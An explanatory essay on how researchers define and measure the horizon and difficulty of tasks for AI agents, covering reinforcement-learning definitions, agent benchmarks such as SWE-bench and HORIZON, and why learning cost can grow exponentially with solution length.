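# Measuring the horizon and difficulty of tasks for AI agents

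## What "horizon" and "difficulty" mean for an agent's task

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and acting. Some agents learned to play Atari games or control simulated robots. Most newer ones run on language models, and they fix software bugs, search the web and carry out experiments. People who train or test agents need a way to describe how long and how hard a task is, partly to guess what training will cost and partly to compare this year's systems with last year's. A task's length is usually called its "horizon", but that word has at least six meanings.

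Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards rather than from worked examples. Researchers who evaluate language-model agents adopted these terms and added a new scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three board, and the exit is in the top-right corner. On each step it can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and nothing else gives a reward. Researchers call toy worlds like this gridworlds, and they call a reward that comes only on completing the task a sparse reward.

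Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on the subject, gives the formal version. A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states (here, the nine squares), a set of actions (the four moves), a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a single number. Each move on this board has only one possible outcome, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The agent's square is enough here, because it doesn't matter how the agent got there.

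A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to the end. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected total reward from taking it and then following a given policy. Suppose the experimenter stops every episode after four moves. The exit is exactly four moves away (two right and two up, in any order), so the agent cannot waste one. Under the best policy, moving right from the start has a Q-value of 1, while moving left into the wall has a Q-value of 0 because the three remaining moves are too few to reach the exit. If the agent instead chooses all its later moves at random, 3 of the 64 possible continuations after a first move right reach the exit, so that move has a Q-value of 3/64, or about 0.05. Moving left still has a Q-value of 0. Over enough episodes, even an agent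 that plays at random would collect evidence that right is a better first move than left.

The sample complexity of a task is the number of steps or attempts a learner needs before it performs the task well. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) define it as the smallest number of steps after which a learning algorithm has at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. In practice, they run the algorithm several times and take the median number of steps it needs.

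A language-model agent goes through the same loop in text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A control program, often called a harness or scaffold, sends the model the user's request and some instructions. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final message, possibly after hundreds of tool calls. In gridworld terms, the tool call is the action and its output is the observation. The accumulated text corresponds only roughly to the state, because it records what the agent has seen and omits everything else on the computer.

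What counts as one action is a convention, and every measure of length depends on it. *Agent Lightning* (2025) and *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both treat everything the model writes in one response as a single action. Counting tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, gives much larger numbers. In the agent runs behind *ReCast* (2026), successful runs averaged 17.2 model responses, or about 5,600 tokens. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) counts each thought, action and result as a separate step, which can make a run look three times as long as counting only actions would.

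### Six things called "horizon"

In reinforcement learning papers, the horizon is often the episode cap, T, which is the most actions an agent may take before the experimenter ends the run. In the 155 games and gridworlds that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, T ranged from 10 to 200, and they sometimes shortened it to keep the number of states manageable. Coding agents have caps too, mostly to save money. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) reports limits of 40 rounds for RepairAgent and up to 100 for OpenHands.

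A discount horizon comes from reinforcement learning, where many algorithms multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, explains that an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T in effect has an expected lifespan of about T steps. A γ of 0.99 therefore means about 100 steps.

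The term "effective horizon" has two different meanings. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. This is log ε / log γ, rounded up, which gives 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses the term this way. Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon, written H, is roughly how many steps a randomly exploring learner must look ahead to pick the right next action, and it has nothing to do with discounting.

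The shortest solution length, L, is the smallest number of actions that can complete the task. On the nine-square board, it is four. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this the intrinsic horizon and writes it as H*. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers, also defines a task's horizon as the number of actions it requires, regardless of which system attempts it.

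Realised length is the number of actions a particular agent took in a particular run, including detours. Authors do not always distinguish it from L. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) models a research agent as an MDP and lists its "horizon" as 20 to 100 steps, where "horizon" means the length of a typical run.

Finally, human time, t, is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. The "time horizon" in many reports on AI progress is based on human time. It is a property of an AI system, defined as the human time of the tasks at which the system succeeds half the time.

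A bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, shows how much these numbers can differ. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution setting, and the setting doubles again each time a user saves and reloads the figure, from 200 to 400 to 800. Fixing this bug is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined how 19 coding agents handled it. The reference fix is three lines in one file.

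| Sense of "horizon" | What determines it | Value for the matplotlib bug |
|---|---|---|
| Episode cap (T) | The experimenter | 100 rounds, at the upper limit for OpenHands |
| Discount horizon | The choice of γ | About 100 steps at γ = 0.99; unlimited at γ = 1 |
| Shortest solution length (L) | The task and the available actions | About 3 actions: open the file, edit it, submit |
| Realised length | The task, the agent and luck | 61 steps for the best agent, which failed |
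| Effective horizon (H) | The task, the reward and how the learner explores | Not known |
| Human time (t) | The task and the person | Under 15 minutes, by the annotators' estimate |

The figure for L is a guess, and it assumes an agent that already knows the answer. Realised length again depends on the unit, since 61 steps would come to about 20,000 tokens at the roughly 320 tokens per response in the *ReCast* data. H, the effective horizon, would be very different for different learners on the same bug. A learner that typed characters at random would practically never produce the right three lines, but one that started from a trained language model might.

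### Why realised length is a poor measure of a task

Realised length is the easiest of these to collect, since every run leaves a log, but it can overstate the length of a task because agents repeat themselves when they fail. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that spends 50 actions on a short, simple task because it keeps failing at one part of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which repeated failures turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. It also describes a real log from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account after that colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 of its 98 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

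Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average, and that their lengths varied more. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), failed runs were also longer in three of four sets of tasks. In the fourth set, the rules end a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so a failing agent had little opportunity to keep going.

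I would be too quick, though, to put all of that down to flailing.

 

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared failed and successful runs using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, those that solved it took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for those that failed. Agents take more steps on harder tasks, and most of their failures are on those tasks, which explains at least part of the first result. On the same task, the more successful agents tended to read more before their first edit and test more afterwards. A long run can therefore result from a hard task, a stuck agent or a careful agent, and the step count alone is not enough to tell which.

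### Long and easy, short and hard

Typing 300 addresses from a list into a web form takes well over 300 actions, all of them obvious. An agent may still make a mistake, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one.

The matplotlib bug is the reverse case. It is one of twelve tasks in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data that none of the 19 agents solved, though each needs at most ten changed lines in a single file. Human annotators estimated that each would take under an hour. The fixes were hardly bigger than those for the 25 tasks that every agent solved (4.75 changed lines on average against 3.76, a gap that chance could easily produce). The best agent found the right file in all twelve, but in ten, on the researchers' reading, it misjudged where to make the fix or how broad to make it. For the matplotlib bug, it edited four files to stop the resolution from doubling, when the fix was to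 avoid saving the doubled value. Grading may explain some of the difficulty, since a fix for an unsolved task had to make about twice as many failing tests pass (2.42 against 1.24).

### Difficulty of doing and difficulty of learning

Suppose the exit on the nine-square board now opens only for an agent that has moved right, up, up, right, in that order. (The state must now include the route so far, or it would no longer be Markov.) The shortest solution is still four moves, and an agent that knows the route can follow it as easily as before. On the original board, 6 of the 256 possible four-move sequences reach the exit, so a learner that guesses at random succeeds in about one attempt in 43. Under the new rule it succeeds in one in 256, which makes the task about six times harder to learn. If the experimenter adds a small reward for each correct move, the task becomes easy to learn again,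 and L is still four.

Laidlaw and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning performs very differently across benchmark environments with similar episode caps and similar numbers of states and actions. A task can be hard even when its rules are fully known. Sutton and Barto give the example of Rubik's cube, which a person can understand completely and still be unable to solve.

Language-model agents do most of their learning before anyone sets the task. A benchmark such as SWE-bench tests an already trained model and records whether it succeeds, so the result reflects how difficult the task is for that model to do. The difficulty of learning the task becomes relevant again when developers train a model further on tasks of this kind.

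### Why evaluators want a measure that does not depend on the agent

Evaluators can define a task's difficulty by whether agents solve it. Mehtiyev and Assunção sort their 500 tasks this way, into 55 that no agent solved, 416 that some did and 29 that all did, and they caution that a different set of agents could change the groups. Difficulty defined this way is awkward for tracking progress because it changes as agents improve. It also can't explain why agents fail, since "hard" only means that they do. With a measure that doesn't depend on the agents, an experimenter can lengthen a task by a known amount and see how the success rate changes, as Wang, Bai and colleagues did with web, operating-system, database and robot tasks.

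The length of the shortest solution does not depend on the agent, but it does depend on the available actions. Wang, Bai and colleagues count eight actions for finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 on a website, from the first search to the checkout. If the agent had a tool that could order a product from a description, the count would drop to one. Sutton and Barto allow actions as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor and as large as deciding to go to graduate school, and the mathematics of an MDP does not determine the right size.

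## Counting the steps of the shortest solution

### How to find it

The surest way to find L, the length of the shortest solution, is to list every state of the task and work outward from the start. On the nine-square board, one move takes the agent to either of two new squares. A second move can reach three more, a third another two, and a fourth reaches the exit, so L is four. This method, called breadth-first search, cannot overlook a shorter route because it checks every state k moves away before any state k + 1 moves away. It is also quick here because it has only nine squares to visit, while there are 256 possible sequences of four moves. A learner without a map has to try sequences instead, which is why the amount of training it needs can grow exponentially with L.

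Most tasks have too many states to list. Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and an ordinary computer has far more possible states. A planner is a program that looks for a solution without visiting every state. It needs a formal description of what must be true before the agent can take each action and what changes afterwards. A*, a method from 1968, adds the number of actions in a partial plan to an estimate of how many more the plan needs, and always extends the plan with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, A* returns a shortest plan.

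*Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (Wang and Li, 2026) describes robot chores in this form and uses an exact solver to find the shortest solution to each. In one example, the robot must put a red pen into an open pencil case and close the case, but a book hides the pen. The shortest solution has four actions: move the book, grab the pen, put it in the case and close the case. If the pen and the case are in the next room, walking there adds a fifth. The solver is given the pen's location from the start, but the robot may have to discover it.

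For many tasks, nobody has written such a description, so evaluators rely on people instead. Wang, Bai and colleagues list expert demonstrations, solvers and formal specifications as ways to establish L. A demonstration with twelve actions shows that L is at most twelve, but a shorter solution might exist. The reference solution that comes with a benchmark task also gives only an upper bound. A lower bound needs a separate argument. For example, a robot that has to move eight objects and can carry only one at a time needs at least eight grabs and eight placements. Such arguments are hard to make for a task like fixing a bug, where a single well-chosen command might replace a dozen edits.

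Adding up a task's requirements can also overestimate the length of its shortest solution. Wang and Li used a second count that adds up the actions needed for each unmet goal and its prerequisites. Over their 84 scenes, this count averaged 24.3 actions, while the solver's shortest solutions averaged 21.7. Their efficiency score for a successful run is the reference length L divided by the number of actions the agent took, capped at 1 in case the agent took fewer than L.

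### What counts as one action

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a ten-action task in which an agent must choose a date on a web page and submit the form. The agent opens the calendar, clicks "Prev" seven times to go back seven months, clicks the day and submits. If the page also accepted typed dates, and typing a whole date counted as one action, the agent could click the field, type the date and submit in three actions. An agent that could run a script on the page might need only one.

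Counting smaller actions lengthens some tasks more than others, so it can change which of two tasks is longer. Compare the ten-click calendar with a login form that asks for an eight-letter name and a twelve-character password. When typing a whole string counts as one action, logging in takes five actions (click, type, click, type, submit), half as many as the calendar. When each keystroke counts, logging in takes 23 and the calendar still takes ten. The count for a Rubik's cube also depends on what counts as a move. The hardest positions need 20 moves if a half turn counts as one move, and 26 if it counts as two.

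Benchmarks differ in what they count as one action. The robot arms that Wang, Bai and colleagues simulated have four kinds of action: return to the default position, move a gripper to a given place, close it, and open it. Moving a cube therefore takes at least four actions. In Wang and Li's tasks, the robot does the same job in two, because "grab" and "put on" include the arm movements. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that one might tentatively compare 60% success at 15 actions on the web with 60% success at eight actions for a robot. I would give that comparison little weight, because a different choice of robot actions could double or halve the robot's count.

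### HORIZON: making tasks longer on purpose

In April 2026, Wang, Bai and colleagues published HORIZON, a benchmark that starts with short tasks and lengthens them step by step. Besides L, they define a compositional depth, s, as the largest number of decision points on any path through the task. A plain sequence of actions has s = 1, while a task of the form "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has s = 3.

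They lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts extra steps that even a perfect agent can't skip:

L(s) = L(base) + Δ(s)

Here Δ(s) is the number of added actions, which grows with s. In the operating-system tasks, each level typically adds one or two permission checks. An agent that had to make a log file writable might now have to make it read-only first and verify the change. In the database tasks, each level may add two or three filtering operations.

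Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one:

L(s) = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₛ + ε(s)

The last term, ε(s), counts the extra actions needed to handle several goals, such as checking that earlier work is still in place. Joining tasks of four, six and five actions, with two such checks, gives an L of 17. Wang, Bai and colleagues use this method for web and robot tasks, and they assume that ε(s) is never negative. This assumption can fail when tasks share actions. For example, two purchases from the same shop need only one login. Some of the checks also may not belong in the shortest solution. One of their examples is checking that a cylinder has not moved while the robot was stacking cubes, which a flawless agent in a predictable simulator could skip.

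The meaning of s also shifts between the definition and the experiments. Under the definition, three independent tasks done one after another are a plain sequence, so s should be 1, but breadth extension makes it 3. In the results, s is the number of subtasks in a task, or the level of extension.

The experiments covered more than 700 tasks and 3,100 runs in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. In all four domains, success held up or declined gently at first and then dropped sharply. The web agents collapsed after very little extension, while the operating-system and database agents kept up moderate success for longer. On web, operating-system and database tasks, the gap between the two models also narrowed once both were failing most of the time. The robot tasks have the most detailed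 published figures:

| Level of extension | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tasks | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second level | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third level | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest tasks | 7.4% | 3.7% |

These are steep falls, but the samples look small. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/27, which is what nine tasks with three runs each would produce. The robot agents also could not notice and correct mistakes, because each model wrote a complete plan before the simulator carried it out. The figures therefore measure how well the models planned without feedback, which is a narrower skill than working through a long task with it.

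HORIZON does not isolate the effect of L. Wang, Bai and colleagues plot success against s, and one level of s adds a different number of actions in each domain. An extra database level might add two filters, while an extra web subtask might add a purchase that takes eight actions. Web agents fail at a lower s than database agents, but we can't infer from this which of them can handle more actions.

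Lengthening a task also makes the instructions longer, gives the agent more constraints to remember, and adds subtasks that may be difficult in their own right. Even a small risk of error at each step compounds over a long task. The web and operating-system tasks chosen for extension were ones on which GPT-5 mini had scored 100% in a baseline run. If it passed some of those by luck, part of the later decline would have appeared without any extension.

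Furuta and colleagues had already shown how much these other factors can matter. They built 50 web tasks by combining two to eight simple ones. Prompted agents based on the GPT models of the day completed 94.0% of the simple tasks but only 24.9% of the combined ones. If the agents had still completed each part 94% of the time, independently of the rest, they would have completed even an eight-part task about 61% of the time. So the parts became harder when combined. One likely reason is that the agents' prompts contained worked examples of the simple tasks but none of the combined ones.

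Furuta and colleagues also reworded the combined instructions, from "do A, and then B" to "do B, after doing A". The agent still had to take the same actions in the same order, so L was unchanged, but success fell from 24.9% to 18.0% for the prompted agents and from 54.8% to 31.0% for smaller models trained on the simple tasks. Of the predictors they highlight, the product of the success rates on the parts correlated most strongly with success across the 50 tasks (0.69). Success was lower with longer instructions (−0.58) and more deeply nested web pages (−0.43).

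### Does it predict success?

The clearest evidence that L predicts success comes from *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026), which describes a simulator in which an AI model sees what a simulated person sees and tells them what to do. A second model plays the person and carries out the instructions. The 120 tasks fall into six families of 20, including guiding a lab clean-up, planning a meal for guests with allergies and finding mislaid objects. The simulated person completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without an assistant.

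To measure length, the *InteractiveWorld* team counted the actions in the best reference solution they had, not those in the models' own runs. They then rescaled the counts within each family:

h = (B − shortest B in the family) / (longest B in the family − shortest B in the family)

B is the reference count for a task, and h runs from 0 for the shortest task in a family to 1 for the longest. In a family whose solutions range from 4 to 20 actions, a task with 12 actions has h = 0.5.

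Averaging over eight models and adjusting for differences between families, they estimated that success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest task to the longest (95% confidence interval: 29 to 58 points). Success fell in all six families, though the decline was not statistically significant in every one. When they fitted a separate curve for each model in each family, 45 of the 48 curves sloped down.

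This is good evidence that longer tasks go wrong more often, at least among tasks of the same kind. It can't show how much each extra action raises the failure rate, because the rescaling treats a family that ranges from 4 to 10 actions like one that ranges from 10 to 60. It also doesn't establish that length causes the failures, since the team point out that the longer tasks may involve more searching, more objects and stricter safety rules. They had to reconstruct some of the reference counts from saved runs, and they call the result provisional.

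They were right not to use the models' own action counts, because even in successful runs these can be close to L in one kind of task and far above it in another. Their efficiency figures show that on the accessibility tasks it passed, Claude Fable 5.1 led the simulated person through 6.75 times as many actions as the reference. On tasks about preventing mistakes, the ratio was 1.20.

Wang and Li's study, from August 2026, is less favourable to L. They tested 15 models on 84 scenes, 57 on a tabletop and 27 indoors, where the robot also had to move between rooms. Each scene came in seven versions, which gave 8,820 runs. They argue that the number of actions leaves out how much an agent has to keep track of. Putting a lipstick into a bag takes the same final actions whether the lipstick is visible or in one of several drawers, but in the second case the agent has to find it first.

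They propose a "task-state horizon" made up of three numbers, all calculated from a shortest solution. The first is the longest time, in steps, that the agent must remember a fact before last needing it. The second is the number of actions needed to uncover the best-hidden fact. The third is the number of relevant facts that change because of outside events.

Wang and Li describe both the shortest solution length and the number of subgoals as only moderately correlated with success. Rank correlations calculated from their scene-by-scene results bear this out:

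| Measure | Tabletop scenes | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution length | About −0.51 | About −0.44 |
| Number of subgoals | About −0.27 | About −0.45 |

The exceptions are large. The models' average success rate was 35.2% on one toy-tidying scene that needs 31 actions, but 9.5% on a dining-table scene that needs 19. It was 5.7% on a food-packing scene that needs 22 actions and 42.9% on another that needs 23.

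Within a family of tasks, length sometimes predicts difficulty better. Success rates were between 37% and 45% in the four toy-tidying scenes that need 25 to 27 actions, and between 14% and 35% in the six that need 29 to 31. This fits the *InteractiveWorld* result, although ten scenes is a small sample.

Some measures of state tracking were better predictors than length. On the tabletop, the best predictor was the share of an agent's attempted actions that were possible at the time (correlation 0.69). Indoors, it was the share of actions that repeated an earlier attempt (−0.71). But both measures come from the agents' own runs, so they can't be known in advance. Repetition may also be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, since a stuck agent will naturally repeat itself. The three numbers in the task-state horizon are available in advance, but these correlations don't measure them, so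 the comparison doesn't show that a better advance measure than L exists.

The study's more convincing evidence comes from disturbances that Wang and Li introduced partway through a run. Moving an object that the agent had already put in the right place lowered tabletop success by 2.7 percentage points. Hiding a relevant object behind something lowered it by 10.4 points, even though this disturbance took effect in fewer runs. Either change takes only a few extra actions to fix, so the difference must come mostly from having to notice the change and search.

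The set-up may also have made long tasks harder. Each model saw only its 16 most recent actions, while the average shortest solution had almost 22. By the end of a typical task, even a perfect agent could no longer see its first actions. If an agent could see more of its past actions, its performance might fall less as tasks get longer.

### Why average turns is a different measure

When nobody has worked out L, evaluators sometimes sort tasks by how long agents spend on them. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 108 office and technical tasks that use real software, such as marking students' homework from an email inbox. It averaged the turns that all its models took on each task, then divided the tasks into equal groups of easy, medium and hard. A turn is one response from the model, which can include several tool calls.

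Groups with more turns generally had lower success rates, but the medium and hard groups did not differ significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 even did better on the hard group than on the medium one. These results are only weak evidence against L as a measure of difficulty, because average turns depend on the models as well as the tasks.

On the same 108 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.3 turns and Qwen3 Coder averaged 28.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lower average did not come from finding shorter solutions, since it succeeded only 3.7% of the time, compared with 14.5% for Qwen3 Coder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate, 38.6%, and averaged 20.2 turns, while its predecessor succeeded 29.9% of the time and averaged 27.3 turns.

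A task's average number of turns rises when models take detours and falls when they give up early. Li and colleagues suggest that models often stopped before they had explored enough. If most models abandon a task after five turns, it is grouped as easy even if the shortest solution needs 30. Testing whether L predicts success on these tasks would require writing an efficient reference solution for each one and sorting the tasks by the length of those solutions.

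## Why learning cost can grow exponentially with solution length

The length of a task's shortest solution, L, affects how hard the task is to learn as well as how hard it is to do. In the simplest kind of task, the amount of trial and error needed to learn the task grows exponentially with L.

### One correct sequence and no hints

Suppose each step offers A actions, exactly one sequence of L actions earns a reward, and the learner chooses every action at random. It chooses correctly at any one step with probability 1/A, so a whole attempt succeeds with probability

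p = (1/A)^L = A^−L

Let E be the expected number of attempts up to the first success. The learner always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and has to start again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E. Solving this gives

E = 1/p = A^L

With four actions and ten steps, a learner would need 4^10, or 1,048,576, attempts on average. Because luck varies, half of all learners would succeed within about 727,000 attempts, but one in twenty would need more than 3.1 million. An eleventh step would quadruple the average, and a twenty-step task would take about 1.1 trillion attempts on average.

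Learning takes so many attempts because each failure gives the learner almost no information. An attempt with nine correct actions gets the same reward, zero, as an attempt with none. A learner that never repeats a failed sequence needs about half as many attempts on average, but the number still quadruples with each extra step.

Researchers call tasks like this combination locks and use them to test learning algorithms. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one with ten actions and a hundred steps, where choosing actions at random earns the top reward with probability 10^−100.

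### The worst case for any learner

A cleverer algorithm can't always do much better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for deterministic tasks, in which an action always has the same result in the same state. Their theorem has two parts, where N is the number of steps needed for a 50% chance of success and the brackets mean rounding up:

- One algorithm can solve every deterministic task with N ≤ T × ⌈A^T/2⌉.
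- For any algorithm, there is some deterministic task with N ≥ T × (⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1).

The algorithm in the first part shuffles all A^T possible sequences, tries half of them once each, and keeps the best. One trial per sequence is enough because its outcome never varies. The half it tries includes an optimal sequence at least 50% of the time.

The second part uses a family of A^T tasks that are identical except that each rewards a different sequence. A failed attempt rules out only the task that rewards the sequence tried, because it looks the same in all the remaining tasks. A learner that stops too early has to guess among those, and it will be right less than half the time across the whole family. For four actions and ten steps, the two limits are nearly equal, at 5,242,880 and 5,242,870 steps.

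The exponent is the episode cap, T, rather than L, because the rewarded sequence in the proof fills the whole episode. If a lock needed ten correct actions and the cap were 200, the first limit would be far too pessimistic.

The theorem also shows only that some tasks are this hard. Most real tasks differ from the lock in some way that makes them easier. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case formula gives about 10^25 training steps, but PPO and DQN, two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

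### Checkpoints

Suppose the ten-step lock clicks after the first five correct actions. The learner can find the first half in about 4^5 = 1,024 attempts, then repeat it while searching for the second half, which takes about 1,024 more. The total is about 2,048 attempts, roughly 500 times fewer than without the click, although L is still ten. To get this saving, the learner must notice the click and keep the first half fixed. If it keeps choosing all ten actions at random, it still needs about a million attempts.

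With k segments of lengths ℓ₁ to ℓₖ, the expected cost is

A^ℓ₁ + A^ℓ₂ + … + A^ℓₖ

This sum depends mostly on the longest segment. A click after eight steps splits the solution into segments of eight and two steps, which take 65,536 + 16 = 65,552 attempts, 32 times as many as an even split. A click after every correct action reduces the total to 40.

Liao simulated this effect in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (February 2026). The task had one correct sequence, any mistake ended in failure, and the learner received no feedback along the way. The number of attempts grew exponentially with L, close to the predicted A^L. In a second condition, landmarks divided the sequence into segments that the learner could solve separately, and the number of attempts grew with the length of the longest segment instead. Liao also made the learner miss some landmarks at random, which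 merged neighbouring segments and quickly brought back exponential growth in L.

Liao designed the segments to be separately solvable, so the simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic. It doesn't test whether a learner could discover useful landmarks for itself. The result about missed landmarks still matters, because rare misses can dominate the average. If a learner had a 10% chance of never noticing the click halfway through the ten-step lock, its expected number of attempts would rise from about 2,000 to about 107,000.

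Checkpoints can help even when most of them are false. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes a task with a hundred steps and two possible actions at each step. At step 50, 1,000 positions look like checkpoints, but only one leads to the solution. A search that doesn't use them may have to examine 2^100 sequences, or about 10^30. A search that first finds all 1,000 and then continues from each one visits at most about 1,001 × 2^51 positions, or 2 × 10^18.

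Checkpoints that lead nowhere still lengthen the search, because the minimum number of positions to visit grows with the total number of checkpoints. The same work considers *q* checkpoints, each at most *a* steps after an earlier one, with the solution equally likely to be at any position within *a* steps of a checkpoint. Any search must then visit at least (*q* + 1) × 2^(*a*−1) positions on average, even if the locations of all the checkpoints are known in advance.

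### A good starting policy

The lock calculation assumed a learner with no prior knowledge. If the learner instead starts with a policy that picks the correct action with probability q at every step, each attempt succeeds with probability q^L. It then needs (1/q)^L attempts on average, so the base of the exponential falls from A to 1/q.

| Chance of the correct action at each step | Expected attempts, 10 steps | Expected attempts, 100 steps |
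|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (random choice among four) | 1,048,576 | 1.6 × 10^60 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | About 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

A hundred-step task in which the agent has a 0.9 probability of choosing correctly at each step is therefore much easier to learn than a ten-step task in which it chooses randomly among four actions. About 13 steps at 0.9 add as much difficulty as one random choice. Difficulty still grows exponentially, but only by a factor of 1.11 per step, so it becomes a problem only in much longer tasks.

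Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, prove a similar result for a search program that uses a policy as its guide. The program always extends the partial sequence with the lowest ratio of length to probability. It finds a solution after examining at most

(length of the solution) / (probability of the solution under the policy)

partial sequences. At 0.9 per step, this limit is about 29 for a ten-step solution and 3.8 million for a hundred-step one. The length appears in the ratio for a good reason. A program that always extended the most probable sequence could follow an endless, fairly probable dead end and never try a less probable route that works.

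Real policies do better at some steps than others, and a high average success rate per step can hide one very bad step. A policy that gives the correct action a probability of 0.99 at 99 steps and 0.001 at the remaining one needs about 2,700 attempts on average to succeed once, compared with 2.7 if every step were at 0.99. Some short bug fixes, such as the one in matplotlib, may be hard for coding agents for this reason.

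### Many solutions, and room for detours

When several sequences work, their probabilities add up, which is why the ordinary exit on the nine-square board was easier to find at random than the one that required a fixed route. The effect is larger when the number of solutions grows with the length of the task. If two of the four actions work at each of ten steps, 2^10 of the 4^10 sequences succeed, and the expected number of attempts is 2^10 instead of the 4^10 needed when only one sequence works.

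Solutions longer than L also count if the learner has time to complete them. Compare two tasks in which the only actions are left and right and the goal is n moves to the right, so L is n in both. In the first, a corridor, moving left undoes one move to the right. In the second, an example chain from *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018), moving left sends the learner back to the start.

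| Moves to the goal | Expected random steps, corridor | Expected random steps, chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 420 | About 2.1 million |

The experience needed to learn the corridor grows roughly with the square of its length, while for the chain it doubles with each extra move. Liu and Brunskill prove more generally that random exploration is efficient in gridworlds where the learner can undo its moves. They suggest that the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is hard for learners that explore randomly because dying sends the player back to the start, much as in the chain.

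The corridor's advantage depends on the episode cap. If every attempt at a ten-move corridor ended after ten steps, a single move left would make an attempt fail, and only one attempt in 1,024 would succeed. Allowing more time can therefore make a task easier to learn, even though the worst-case formula grows exponentially with T.

### Directed exploration

So far the learner has explored at random, which the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls undirected exploration. Undirected exploration includes the common method of usually taking the action that currently looks best and occasionally taking a random one. In directed exploration, the learner keeps track of what it has tried and deliberately goes where it has not been.

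R-MAX, an algorithm from 2002, does this through optimism. It assumes that any action it has not yet tried in a given state will earn the highest possible reward from then on. It plans the best policy under that assumption, follows it for an episode, and replaces the assumptions with what it observes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in a deterministic task, every episode either follows an optimal policy or tries at least one new combination of state and action. If there are S states, there are only S × A combinations to try, so the learning cost is at most

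S × A × T steps

If the learner in the ten-step lock can see how many correct actions it has entered, or that it has made a mistake, there are 11 states (ten positions before the lock opens and one failed state) and 44 state-action combinations. R-MAX then needs at most 44 attempts, or 440 steps. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes the same comparison for a lock with two actions. A learner that does not adapt its exploration has to guess all the correct actions at once, while the experience that optimistic exploration needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

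*PC-PG* (2020) reports an experiment on a harder lock with ten actions. The learner received a small penalty for each correct step, no penalty for failing, and a reward only at the end. PPO solved the two-step version but failed on all the longer ones, while PC-PG, an algorithm with directed exploration, solved every length tested. This is good evidence that directed exploration can solve a long lock, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the penalties also trained PPO to avoid the correct steps.

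This is consistent with the worst-case theorem because, in that proof, every history of actions leads to a different state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps. For four actions and ten steps, there are 349,525 states in which the learner must act, and the R-MAX limit is about 14 million steps. Directed exploration helps most when there are few states and the learner can tell them apart.

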